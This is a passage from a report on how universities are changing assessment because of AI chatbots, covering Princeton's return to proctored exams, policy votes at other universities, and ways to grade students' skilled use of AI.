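Many teachers have accepted these drawbacks. At Princeton University, take-home finals fell 71%, from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 in spring 2026, according to a student newspaper count quoted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). In-person exams rose by more than half between spring and autumn 2025, and the economics department now holds only in-person finals. But papers, projects and presentations also increased by 61 over the year, about half the drop in take-home finals, so some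 of the shift was towards other work that students can do with a chatbot at home.

Princeton students had taken exams without supervisors since 1893, under an honour code that required them to report cheating. In May 2026, the faculty voted, with one vote against, to supervise all in-class exams from July (Bonette, 2026, *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*). The reasons given in the proposal were that AI had made cheating easier and that small devices made it harder for other students to notice. In a survey of 806 students, 50.1% favoured supervision and 44.9% opposed it.

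Several graduates wrote to the alumni magazine to mourn the loss of trust, and one argued that it would be better to address cheating by redesigning assessments and reducing the pressure on students. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, the dean later said that midterms had led to only one referral for a code violation. The magazine also found that students thought little had changed. One referral can't show whether the supervisors deterred cheating or missed it.

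Other American universities are divided. *Princeton introduces proctoring changing century old honor code*, from the registrars' association AACRAO, reports that Stanford's Faculty Senate voted in spring 2026 to allow supervision after a pilot, while a college-wide proposal at Middlebury failed in December 2025. Students may also push teachers towards supervised exams. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *What's Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?*, one student said many of his friends now avoid courses with take-home exams, after a suspiciously high average in one of his.

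These votes cover only exam rooms. Individual teachers often decide whether students should hand in their chats. The workshop participant who set the oversized project requires students to put a statement about AI use at the top of every assignment and to cite any use as they would a book. Other participants described departments with no common rule, where some colleagues allow AI freely and others make students separate their own work from the chatbot's.

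### Assessing skilled use of the chatbot

Some teachers object to all of these designs, arguing that students will have AI at work, so assessments should test how well they use it. Several workshop participants already set projects that students could not finish without AI. In one networking course, students used AI to set up experiments from current research. They felt they had contributed far more than they could have without it, but it was unclear how much they had learned.

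Such projects raise a fairness problem because better models cost money. Teachers can arrange access through the university or show students how to use good free models. Students who object to commercial AI on ethical or environmental grounds can run a small open model themselves, but it will usually be weaker. Akbar and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to how well students frame problems and guide and criticise the model than to the quality of its output.

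To grade that, a teacher needs evidence of who made the decisions, and so must again ask what the student adopted from the chatbot. A student might ask the chatbot to criticize its own output, or paste the marking scheme into the chat. Workshop participants who set these projects combined the finished product with demonstrations and oral questions, asking students to justify a choice, name an alternative or say what would happen if a requirement changed.

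Skill with a chatbot also doesn't replace the skills a course is supposed to teach. In the 700-student programming course, students produced working projects, but more of them failed the in-person tests. The teacher would not have known about this problem if she had graded only the projects.
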